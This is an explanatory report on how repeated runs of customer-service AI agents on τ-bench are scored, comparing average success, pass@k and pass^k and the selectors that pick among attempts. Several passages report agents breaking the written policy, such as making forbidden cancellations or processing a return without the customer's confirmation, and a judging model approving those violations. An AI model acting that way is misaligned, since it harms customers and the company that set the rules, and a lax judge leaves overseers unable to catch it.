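# Scoring Repeated Runs of Tool-Using AI Agents: Average Success, pass@k and pass^k on τ-bench

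## How τ-bench tests an agent and what repeated runs record

τ-bench is a benchmark for AI agents that do customer-service work. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of grading them. An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model with access to software tools, so that it can look up an order or cancel a flight as well as write text. The name is short for "tool-agent-user" (τ is the Greek letter tau). Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, published the benchmark on June 17, 2024. In each test case a second language model plays a customer, the agent deals with the customer's request under a written company policy, and by the end the company's database has to be in the right state.

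An agent can pass a test case on one run and fail the same case on the next. *τ-Bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's gpt-4o passed about 61% of the retail cases on average but had only about a 25% chance of passing the same case on all eight runs. Evaluators therefore run each case several times and combine the results into one score. This can be the average success rate, the chance of at least one success in k tries (pass@k), or the chance of success in all k tries (pass^k). These scores can rank the same agents differently.

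In this report, a *method* is the complete agent under test: the model, its prompt, the surrounding code and the sampling settings. A *task* is one benchmark case, with its user instructions, starting database and required outcome. A *trial* is one complete run of a method on one task and ends in a pass or a fail.

### One retail task from start to finish

In one of the tasks that Yao and colleagues print in full, a model plays a shopper named Mei Davis, following a short instruction that the agent never sees. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. She should bring up both requests together. If she can have only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, but also wants to know how much each would save. The instruction adds that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief."

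The agent receives the store's policy document. Two of its rules matter here: the agent needs the customer's confirmation before it changes anything, and it may process a return or an exchange on a delivered order only once. Once a return goes through, the order's status changes from "delivered" to "return requested", and the order no longer qualifies for an exchange. The bottle, bed and chair are all in one order, so Mei Davis cannot have both things she asks for.

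The agent can access the database only through tools, which are Python functions that read or write particular records. The return tool, for example, takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method for the refund. The retail domain has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The tools' code enforces some policy rules, so the agent gets an error message if it enters a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy text. In the airline domain, the free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class. The agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, and the booking tool accepts a wrong number.

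A passing trial of the Mei Davis task goes roughly as follows. The simulated customer opens with her two requests. The agent identifies her, reads the order and finds that the bottle cost $54.04. It then looks up the cheaper beds and chairs and calculates that the exchange would save $41.64. It tells her both amounts and explains that the order allows only one of the two requests. She picks the return and confirms it when the agent asks, and the agent calls the return tool. The simulated customer then sends a stop marker, which ends the conversation and starts the grading.

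### What counts as a pass

The reward for a trial is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. For the first, the benchmark's code compares the final database with the single correct one, and any difference gives 0. In this task, the correct database differs from the starting one only by the return of that water bottle, from that order, with the refund going to one particular credit card. For the second, the code searches the agent's messages for required strings, here "54.04" and "41.64". There is no partial credit, so an agent that processes the right return but never mentions the $41.64 gets the same 0 as an agent that exchanges the chair by mistake.

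Nothing else about the conversation affects the grade. The agent can look up records in any order, ask any number of questions and phrase its answers in any way. This rule makes grading quick and removes the need for a human or a model to judge the dialogue, but it also lets some bad conversations pass. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that breaks the policy by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm, and still passes.

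Grading by final state works only if each instruction leads to exactly one correct database. If an instruction left out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next, and an agent that did everything right would pass the first and fail the second. The agent would look inconsistent because of a fault in the task. The designers tried to remove such gaps by running an agent on each instruction, reading the conversation, and revising the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with the model gpt-4-turbo and checked by hand each task with a success rate at or near zero. Even so, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

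The original release has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Retail customers want to cancel or change pending orders, return or exchange delivered ones, update an address or get information. The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The airline policy is more complicated than the retail one, with special rules for combining payment methods, checked bags, and changes and cancellations. The designers chose a small set of carefully checked tasks, with many trials of each, over a large set that they could not check.

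### Later versions

In the original tasks, only the agent had tools. On June 11, 2025, Sierra announced a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer has tools too. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain where the agent has to guide a customer through a repair, for instance by asking them to check the status bar and turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone. They generated 2,285 tasks by combining small faults and kept a balanced sample of 114. The third version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, came out on March 18, 2026. It added live voice conversations, corrections to the older tasks, and a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Harbor's public listing of the dataset, *tau3-bench*, gives a total of 375 tasks across the four domains. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, released in September 2026, tests whether a model can build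 a working service agent from a company's records. The best model working alone, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the tasks.

Scores differ so much across these versions and their domains that a τ-bench percentage means little unless both are given. On telecom, gpt-4.1 averaged 34% in the 2025 paper, while GPT-5 scores 95.8% on the public leaderboard, according to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark for the UK government's open-source testing framework. On banking, which is much harder, the best model passed about 25% of tasks at the March 2026 release, and Barres reported 37.4% by May.

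### Why identical runs differ

Every trial of a task starts with the same database state, policy and customer instruction, and the tools return the same output for the same input. The randomness comes from the two language models.

A language model generates text one fragment at a time, computing a probability for every possible next fragment. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable fragment, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. The original experiments ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording varied from trial to trial even though the agent's text was not sampled at random.

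A small change of wording can have large effects, because each model writes its next message in response to the whole conversation so far. Suppose that in one trial the simulated Mei Davis learns that she can have only one of her two requests and asks how much each would save. The agent works out both figures and reports them. In another trial, she tells the agent to do whatever saves more. The agent may then compare the amounts without stating them, process the correct return, and fail because it never wrote the string "41.64". The agent's settings and the customer's goals were the same in both trials. Real customers also word the same problem differently, so Yao and colleagues deliberately use this variation to test whether an agent can cope with it.

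Setting both temperatures to 0 does not remove the variation. Barres and colleagues did this for all their τ²-bench runs, to make the output more predictable, and ran each task four times. If the four trials of each task had been identical, every task would have ended with four passes or four fails, and the chance of passing all k trials would have been the same for every k. Instead, it fell as k grew, and faster on telecom than on airline tasks. The usual explanation is rounding. A provider's servers process many requests together, and the grouping slightly alters the arithmetic, which occasionally changes which fragment is most probable. Two trials of the same task can then diverge, as they do after a random draw.

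### The results table and the three scores

Running a method n times on each of M tasks gives a table with M rows and n columns. Each cell is 1 if the trial passed and 0 if it failed. The invented example below has four tasks with four trials each, and c is the number of passes in each task's row.

| Task | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | c | c/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
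| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The order of the columns is arbitrary, since trial 1 of task A has no connection with trial 1 of task B. But an evaluator who ran each task only once would have just one of these columns, and would report 50%, 25% or 75% depending on the column.

Published results often rest on one run of each task. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 once on each airline task and got 0.580, or 29 passes out of 50. The leaderboard's figure for the same model is 0.625, or 125 passes out of 200, from four runs of each task. The two set-ups also had different limits on conversation length, so chance may not account for the whole gap. Cost is the main reason to run so few trials. Barres and colleagues paid about $40 for one trial of every task in their three domains with gpt-4.1 in both roles,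 and longer jobs cost far more. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the paper behind hyper-τ-bench, reports only one attempt at each of its 53 building jobs, so it doesn't show how much a second attempt would have differed.

The success probability p of a task is the chance that a given method passes it on one trial. We can't observe p directly. The observed share c/n estimates it, but only roughly when there are four trials. A task with p = 0.8 passes all four trials 41% of the time and three of the four equally often. It passes two 15% of the time, and one or none just under 3% of the time. Tasks A and B in the table could therefore have the same p.

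The value of p depends on the method, the task and the model that plays the customer. The original benchmark used gpt-4-0613 as the customer and τ²-bench used gpt-4.1, so the same agent may have a different p on the same retail task in the two benchmarks.

The three scores summarise the table as follows.

- *Average success* is the mean of c/n over all tasks.
- *pass@k* ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k independent trials of a task passes, averaged over tasks.
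- *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k independent trials of a task pass, averaged over tasks.

In the invented table, 8 of the 16 trials passed, so average success is 0.50. Each task has four trials, so pass@4 and pass^4 can be counted directly. Three of the four tasks have at least one pass, so pass@4 is 0.75, and only task A passed all four trials, so pass^4 is 0.25. When each task has more than k trials, standard formulas estimate both scores from c and n.

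If an agent has a probability p = 0.8 of passing a single task on each trial, its average success is p, or 0.80. Over k = 4 trials, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.0016, or about 0.998. The chance that all four pass is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is reasonable here because each one starts with a fresh conversation and the agent remembers nothing of earlier ones. The gap between the two probabilities grows with more trials. At k = 8, the chance of at least one pass is practically 1, and the chance of eight passes is about 0.17.

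Even specialists can misread the notation. Barres and colleagues at one point describe pass^k as "the fraction of k independent runs that succeed", which is average success. The original paper defines it as the chance that all k trials pass, so three passes out of four earn no credit at k = 4. When k = 1, the chance that at least one trial passes and the chance that all trials pass both equal p. A model's pass^1 on a τ-bench leaderboard is therefore its average success rate and doesn't measure consistency, however many trials went into it.

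## The case for ranking by average success

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents to answer its customers. Each customer brings one request, the agent gets one attempt, and the company wants as many requests as possible handled correctly. It should choose the agent with the higher average success. If the benchmark's tasks resemble the customers' requests, an agent that averages 0.61 will handle about 610 of every 1,000 requests correctly, and one that averages 0.58 will handle about 580. These totals don't depend on which requests each agent is good at.

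### What the average estimates

Average success estimates the chance that the agent passes a randomly chosen task on one attempt, which is the mean of the success probability p over tasks. Running each task once estimates the same quantity as running it 80 times, only with more error. The standard formulas for pass@k and pass^k require at least k trials per task. Someone must also choose k, and a developer could choose the value that favours its own method.

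Average success gives every trial the same weight, so turning one fail into a pass raises the score by the same amount on any task. Under pass@k, the increase depends on how many of the task's other trials passed. With eight trials per task and k = 4, a sixth, seventh or eighth pass doesn't raise the standard estimate for a task. The estimate reaches its maximum at five passes, because any four of the eight trials must then include a pass.

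Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in the original τ-bench paper, but they made average success their "main metric for comparing agents". They left out methods that reflect on a failed attempt and try again because agents in real use "only have one chance to serve the user".

Ranking by average success doesn't require choosing a k, but combining results across domains requires choosing weights. Yao and colleagues' overall score weights the retail and airline domains equally, although retail has more than twice as many tasks. On this score, Anthropic's claude-3-sonnet narrowly beat Mistral's mistral-large, 27.0% to 26.6%. Claude-3-sonnet scored 26.3% on retail and 27.6% on airline, while mistral-large scored 30.7% and 22.4%. If every task had counted equally, mistral-large would have led by 28.2% to 26.7%. Which model is better for a company depends on its mix of requests.

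### A Bayesian estimate gives the same order

The raw average can look too crude when there are few trials. A task that passed four times out of four gets c/n = 1, although its p could easily be 0.8. A Bayesian estimate accounts for this uncertainty by starting from a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p, and updating it on the results. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Don't Pass@k*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, that this estimate gives the same ranking as the raw average if the prior is uniform and every method has the same number of trials.

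For pass/fail results the proof is short. A uniform prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c passes in n trials, the mean of the updated distribution is

(c + 1) / (n + 2).

A task with four passes out of four now gets 5/6, or 0.83, and a task with none gets 0.17. Let a be the method's average success. Averaging the Bayesian estimates over the same tasks gives

1/(n + 2) + [n/(n + 2)] × a.

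Since n is the same for every method, the first term and the factor in front of a are constants, and the factor is positive. Ranking methods by a therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the Bayesian estimate, including any ties. With four trials per task, averages of 0.80 and 0.70 become Bayesian estimates of 0.70 and 0.63.

Unequal numbers of trials can change the order. An average of 0.80 from four trials becomes 0.70, but an average of 0.78 from eight trials becomes 0.72. A different prior can also change the order. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested a prior built from one extra run at temperature 0. With one ordinary trial per question, this prior brought the ranking closer to the 80-trial ranking on three mathematics benchmarks but moved it further away on a fourth.

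The theorem compares two estimates of the mean of p, but it gives no reason to prefer that quantity to another. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent passes twice in a row would estimate p² instead. Under the same uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate of p² is (c + 1)(c + 2) / [(n + 2)(n + 3)], and its mean over tasks depends on both the number of passes and how they are distributed among tasks. Two evaluators with the same data and prior could therefore rank the methods differently because they are estimating different quantities.

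### How many trials a ranking needs

The case for average success also rests on stability. According to the *Don't Pass@k* project page, the research began when the team ran 11 models eight times on a set of questions and ranked them. The ranking changed after one more trial, and had changed again by 16. The team continued to 80 trials and asked which score stabilizes in the fewest trials.

Hariri and colleagues first ran a simulation, where they knew the true ranking. They gave each of 11 synthetic models a fixed success probability on each of 30 questions. The models' true averages ran from 0.23 to 0.73, with one exact tie. They then generated 1,000 results tables of 80 trials each. As the trials accumulated, they ranked the models by the average, by pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8, and by several other scores including pass^k. They compared each ranking with the true one using Kendall's rank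 correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair.

The ranking by average success started closer to the true ranking and matched it after far fewer trials. All the scores eventually produced the same ranking, so for these synthetic models the slower ones were delayed by noise. This is probably because pass@k gives most questions nearly the same score. At k = 8, a question with p = 0.5 scores 0.996 and a question with p = 0.8 scores almost exactly 1. The ranking then depends on the few questions that a model rarely solves, and low success rates are hard to estimate.

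Even ranking by average success took many trials to separate models with similar true averages. Two of the synthetic models had true averages of 0.608 and 0.621. After 80 trials of every question, ranking by average put them in the right order 83.7% of the time, and it took 199 trials to reach about 95%.

The researchers then tested real models on four sets of 30 competition problems: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024 and of 2025, the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). They ran 11 models, counting one model at three levels of reasoning effort as three, with 80 trials per question. To see how much the results depended on which trials came first, they drew 80 trials at random from the 80, with repeats allowed, and added them one at a time. They repeated this 100,000 times, each time recording how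 many trials it took for the ranking to match a reference ranking and stay the same from then on.

| Benchmark | Trials until the ranking by average settled (mean) | The same for the best pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| AIME 2024 | settled by trial 75 at the latest | often failed to settle |
| AIME 2025 | did not reliably settle within 80 | often failed to settle |

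pass@4 and pass@8 never settled on any of the four. When the researchers increased the pool to 20 models, every benchmark had at least one random draw in which even the ranking by average failed to settle.

These numbers are far above the four trials per task that Barres and colleagues ran on τ²-bench, but they don't apply directly to τ-bench. Most τ-bench domains have more than 30 tasks, which makes a ranking more stable. Unlike a mathematics problem, a τ-bench task also involves a simulated customer whose wording changes from one trial to the next.

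### The choice of reference ranking

The mathematics experiments used the ranking by average success over all 80 trials as the reference, so pass@k counted as settled only if it reproduced that order. But a model can solve more questions at least once than another and still have a lower average. The correct pass@k ranking then differs from the reference, and extra trials only make the mismatch more certain. If the researchers had used pass@8 over 80 trials as the reference, a real difference between the two orders would have counted against the average instead.

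There is some evidence that the scores' true rankings differ. In their follow-up, Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 models on HMMT using all 80 trials, and the ranking by pass@2 had a correlation of 0.937 with the ranking by average. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so about six pairs were in opposite orders, even though both rankings used the same results. Some of the six may be near ties that a fresh set of trials would reverse. However, neither pass@2 nor pass^2 exactly reproduced the average's order on any of the four benchmarks. In the earlier experiment, pass@4 and pass@8 also failed to settle on the average's order in any of the 100,000 random draws. A score that had the same true order and was merely noisier should have done so at least occasionally.

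The simulation is therefore better evidence about noise than the mathematics results are. The gap between 44.2 and 69.5 trials combines the extra noise in pass@k with any real disagreement between the two scores, and the published figures don't separate them.

The follow-up paper acknowledges that ranking methods have no universal gold standard, and that "converges faster" is ambiguous until someone specifies the target. Its example compares the average with Bradley–Terry, a standard way of turning head-to-head wins into strength ratings. Suppose three models, A, B and C, attempt eight questions. Only A solves the first three, A and B both solve the next three, and B and C both solve the last two. The average puts A first, with six solved to B's five and C's two. Bradley–Terry puts B first, largely because C solves two questions that A misses but none that B misses. Repeating the eight questions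 a thousand times with the same results would leave both rankings unchanged.

Hariri and colleagues give several reasons for choosing the average as their reference. It can be read directly as the chance that a model solves a randomly drawn question, and it approaches the true chance with enough data. It also doesn't rely on a theory of how head-to-head contests work. These are good reasons for someone who wants to know that chance, but they matter little to someone who will run an agent ten times and keep the best result.

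A fairer test of noise would compare each method's ranking from a few trials with its own ranking at 80 trials. The follow-up does this for many ranking methods, using one trial per question. It leaves out pass@k because pass@k needs at least two trials to differ from the average. On the four benchmarks combined, the average's one-trial ranking had a correlation of 0.865 with its own 80-trial ranking. The figure was higher, at 0.892, for Nanson's rule, a nineteenth-century election method that here treats each question as a voter. But Nanson's one-trial rankings agreed less well with the 80-trial ranking by average than the average's own did, with a correlation of 0.807. If stability were the only criterion, these data would favor Nanson's rule over the average.

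Part of the noise in pass@k may also come from how evaluators usually estimate it. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues pool information across tasks to estimate pass@k from fewer trials. The better such methods work, the less reason noise gives an evaluator who cares about pass@k to report the average instead.

### Two agents with the same average

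The main objection to average success is that it hides how consistent an agent is. An agent that passes half the tasks every time and fails the other half every time has an average of 0.50, and so does an agent that passes every task half the time. Yao and colleagues, who designed *τ-bench*, write that agents need consistency as well as a high average. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* similarly argues that averaging collapses the differences between tasks and the variation between runs into a single number. It used a statistical model that separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task. On AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents, this left the rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty.

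A defender of the average can reply that a customer with one request has a 50% chance of success with either agent. With the first agent, this is the chance that the request is one the agent can handle, and with the second, it is the chance that the run goes well. If 1,000 customers bring independent requests in the same proportions as the benchmark, the company's total number of successes also has the same probability distribution for both agents.

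I think this reply is correct for the company described at the start of the section, but its assumptions are easy to break.

Requests may not arrive independently. When a storm closes an airport, hundreds of passengers ask for the same kind of change on the same day. The first agent might then get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong, while the second would get about half right.

Once the company knows which requests the first agent always fails, it can also send those to human staff and let the agent handle the rest without errors. It can't do this with the second agent, whose failures are spread evenly over every kind of request. But if customers can try again after a failure, the second agent is better, because two attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 75%, while the first agent's stays at 50%.

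## The case for ranking by at least one success in k tries

A second attempt helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, as programmers often can. A programmer can ask a language model for 100 versions of a function, run the same tests on each and keep one that passes. The failed versions use computing time but do no other harm. If the model writes a correct version only 5% of the time, the programmer has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one. For this use, pass@100 is a much better guide than the model's average success rate of 5%.

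Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to score OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote 164 short programming problems with unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and check its outputs. A Codex model with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and produced at least one correct function for 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. Kulal and colleagues had already used pass@k in 2019, but Chen and colleagues introduced a better way to estimate it.

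### Estimating pass@k by counting groups of trials

Running each task k times and recording whether any trial passed gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, because one lucky trial changes a task's score from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 attempts at each problem and, for values of k up to 100, averaged the pass-or-fail result over every possible group of k attempts.

Suppose a task has n trials, of which c pass, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. A group of k trials contains no pass only if all k come from the n − c failures. There are C(n − c, k) such groups, so the share of groups with at least one pass is

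1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If a task has fewer than k failures, every group of k runs includes a pass, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean of these estimates over tasks.

If an agent attempts a task five times and passes on trials 2 and 4, its pass@3 estimate is based on the C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups of three trials. Only the group with trials 1, 3 and 5 has no pass, so the estimate is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

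The estimate is unbiased, which means it would be right on average over many repeats of the whole experiment. The k trials in any group are independent, so the group contains at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the groups doesn't change that expected value.

Putting the observed pass rate c/n into the same expression in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. If a task's true p is 0.4, its true pass@3 is 0.784. Over all possible results of five trials, the group formula averages exactly 0.784, while this shortcut averages 0.700. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k. The gap shrinks as n grows, so the shortcut can make a method look better merely because someone ran it more times.

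### What pass@k shows about an agent

A developer whose agent fails a task wants to know whether the agent can do it at all. Suppose the agent attempts two airline tasks eight times each, and never passes the first but passes the second once. Its average success on the two tasks differs by only 0.125, but the pass@8 estimates are 0 and 1. The single pass shows that the agent can complete the second task with its current model, prompt and tools, so retrying or making its behaviour more consistent might be enough. The first task may need a better model or an extra tool, or it may be faulty. But eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible, because an agent with a 10% chance of passing each trial fails all eight 43% of the time.

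Across the benchmark, the gap between average success and pass@k is the most that k attempts could add to the success rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, sum up pass@k as "Can retries rescue the task?" Average success alone doesn't show how large this gap is. The two agents compared earlier both averaged 0.50, but only one could gain from retries. The gap also matters in training because, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *TopoCurate*, reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from a task whose attempts all end the same way.

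Sampling settings can favour one score over the other. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be correct. The original τ-bench experiments ran the agent at temperature 0, so they may understate the pass@k those models could have reached.

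### How much weight rare successes get

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, worked out how pass@k combines tasks a model rarely solves with tasks it often solves. They defined Cover@τ as the share of tasks whose success probability is at least τ, a level between 0 and 1. This τ has no connection with τ-bench, so we write the level as t and the share as G(t) to avoid confusion. For the agent that passes every task half the time, G(t) is 1 up to t = 0.5 and 0 above it. For the agent that always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest, G(t) is 0.5 at every level above 0.

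A task with success probability p has a chance 1 − (1 − p)^k of at least one pass in k tries. That chance is also the area under the curve k(1 − t)^(k−1) between t = 0 and t = p. In other words, a task earns a certain weight for every level that its p reaches, and the weight is greatest at the lowest levels. Averaging over tasks gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)^(k−1) G(t) dt.

The weights add up to 1 and form a Beta(1, k) distribution. When k = 1, all levels have equal weight and the integral is average success. When k = 8, levels below 0.25 have 90% of the weight and levels above 0.5 have only 0.4%. Raising a task's p from 0 to 0.25 therefore adds 0.90 to its pass@8, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.004. As k grows further, nearly all the weight shifts to levels just above 0, and pass@k approaches the share of tasks with any nonzero chance of success.

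A model that solves a problem at least once in many tries may just be guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. With 8,192 attempts per problem, it solved every one at least once. Random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 tries 97% of the time.

Most τ-bench tasks are much harder to guess, because the final database has to match the correct one exactly. But some require only a yes-or-no decision. If the policy forbids a cancellation that the customer wants, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that wrongly cancels in half its trials and refuses in the other half has a pass@4 of 0.94 on that task. Its average success of 0.50 better reflects how well it follows the policy.

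This objection is weaker for small k. With k = 4, levels above 0.25 hold 32% of the weight, so a method can't score well through occasional luck alone.

### Retries in customer service

The programmer can discard 99 bad functions before anyone uses them, but a customer usually makes a request once and has to accept the result. Milletarì and Kundu argue that, from the user's point of view, an agent should solve a task without repeated requests, and that retries on long tasks can take a lot of time and computing.

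A failed attempt can also ruin the next one. Every τ-bench trial starts with a fresh database, but in a real shop the second attempt starts with whatever the first one left behind. Suppose Mei Davis had chosen the exchange and the agent processed the return by mistake. The order's status would then be "return requested", and no later attempt could make the exchange. If an agent has p = 0.5 and half of its failures make later success impossible, a second attempt raises the chance of success to 62.5%, not the 75% that pass@2 would give.

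Damaging failures are common on some tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) counted the trials in which an agent changed the database when the correct outcome required no change. Without extra safeguards, this happened in 58 of 300 airline trials and 2 of 240 retail trials. The airline policy requires the agent to refuse under many conditions, and the tasks encourage it to comply anyway.

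Even when a failure does no damage, someone has to notice it before trying again. τ-bench can detect failures because each task comes with the correct final database. A live service doesn't have this, so it needs another way to recognise a good attempt.

### What a selector can achieve

A selector is whatever picks which of several attempts to use, such as a test suite, a person or a judging model. If it picks at random, the chosen attempt is as likely to be correct as any single attempt, so the expected score across tasks is average success, however large k is. If it always picks a correct attempt when there is one, the expected score is pass@k, the highest any selector can reach. A selector that makes some mistakes usually scores between the two, but one that picks wrong attempts more often than chance would can score below average success.

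Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a selector that accepts or rejects each attempt and then picks at random among those it accepted. Let r be the chance that it accepts a correct attempt and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. It then accepts any given attempt with probability s = rp + w(1 − p), and the final choice is correct with probability

(rp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k].

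The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The second is the chance that the selector accepts at least one attempt, since the task counts as a failure if it accepts none. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged, so success levels off at rp/s. With p = 0.5, r = 0.9 and w = 0.3, four attempts give a success rate of 0.73, and the limit is 0.75. The agent's pass@k rises from 0.94 at k = 4 to almost exactly 1 at k = 16.

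Real selectors have often scored far below pass@k. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to pick among 100. Picking the attempt with the highest average log-probability under the model raised the score from 37.7% to 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain. Iyengar reports that majority voting among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% on a set of mathematics problems, although at least one answer was correct for 98% of them. *Large Language Monkeys* likewise found that voting and reward models stopped improving before 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

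Agents have the same difficulty with their own work. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on a mix of tasks, including 50 from τ²-bench. More attempts raised pass@k, but when the agents had to choose one of their own attempts, their success rate was consistently lower than pass@k.

Choosing a wrong result can do more harm than missing a correct one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled a programmer who keeps generating code until some version passes imperfect tests. Easy problems get solved in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where code that passes the tests is more likely to contain a hidden bug. When the model included a penalty for such bugs, extra attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses. In customer service, the equivalent is a wrong refund that the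 selector approves.

### A judging model that passed almost everything

Im's study shows how a judging model might perform as a selector on τ²-bench. He ran two agents, based on gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four set-ups, one without safeguards and three with different checks on database changes, for a total of 2,160 trials. A separate gpt-4.1-mini judge then read each conversation and its tool calls and decided whether the agent had succeeded, without access to the answer key or the policy.

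The judging model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a trial twice, but it matched the benchmark's grading on only 56.2% of trials. It passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the benchmark had failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark had passed. Its approval was almost no evidence of success, because 55.0% of the trials it passed were correct, compared with 53.4% of all trials.

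The benchmark's grading can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the trials. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 trials, the benchmark's grades matched their labels of task success 81.8% of the time, and the judging model's grades matched 58.4% of the time. In 11 of the sampled trials, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as a cancellation. The judging model passed all 11, even when Im gave it the policy, and passed 10 when he gave it the full conversation instead of a shortened one.

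A stronger model, gpt-5.6 Sol, did better on the 120 labelled trials. Without the policy, it agreed with the human labels of task success 73.7% of the time but passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 trials that the two people had judged fully correct.

Iyengar's formula gives a rough estimate of how these error rates would affect a selector. The table applies it to a task with p = 0.5. The rates for gpt-4.1-mini come from its disagreements with the benchmark's grading, and those for gpt-5.6 Sol come from the weighted human labels of task success.

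| Selector | Accepts a correct attempt (r) | Accepts a wrong attempt (w) | Success, k = 4 | Success, k = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol, no policy | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0.26 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Perfect selector | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With gpt-4.1-mini as the selector, running the agent 16 times would bring almost no benefit. The last row for gpt-5.6 Sol is more encouraging than you would expect from its raw agreement with people. A judge that rejects most good attempts but never accepts a bad one does poorly with four attempts and well with 16, because more attempts can make up for wrong rejections, though not for wrong approvals.

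These figures assume that the judge has the same error rates on every task and that its errors on different attempts are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. A judge that misreads one policy rule may reject every correct attempt at a task, in which case more attempts won't help. A panel of judges may all make the same mistake. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark passed at least six of eight judging models. The wrong-approval rate of 0 also comes from a small sample, and Im tested judges from only one company. His results are a good reason to measure a selector's error rates before relying on it, but they don't show that every judging model would be useless.

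### Rehearsing attempts in a copy of the database

A defender of pass@k can answer the objection about irreversible changes by proposing that the agent make each attempt in a separate copy of the database, and that the company carry out only the one the selector picks. The customer would see one result, and the discarded attempts would do no damage, just like the programmer's failed functions.

Copying a live system is often difficult, though, because a company's database may hold millions of records under different privacy and access rules. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, built a simulator that doesn't need a copy. When the agent proposes an action, another model looks up the relevant records in the real database, without changing anything, and predicts what the action would return. The agent can then simulate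 several attempts before one of them takes effect.

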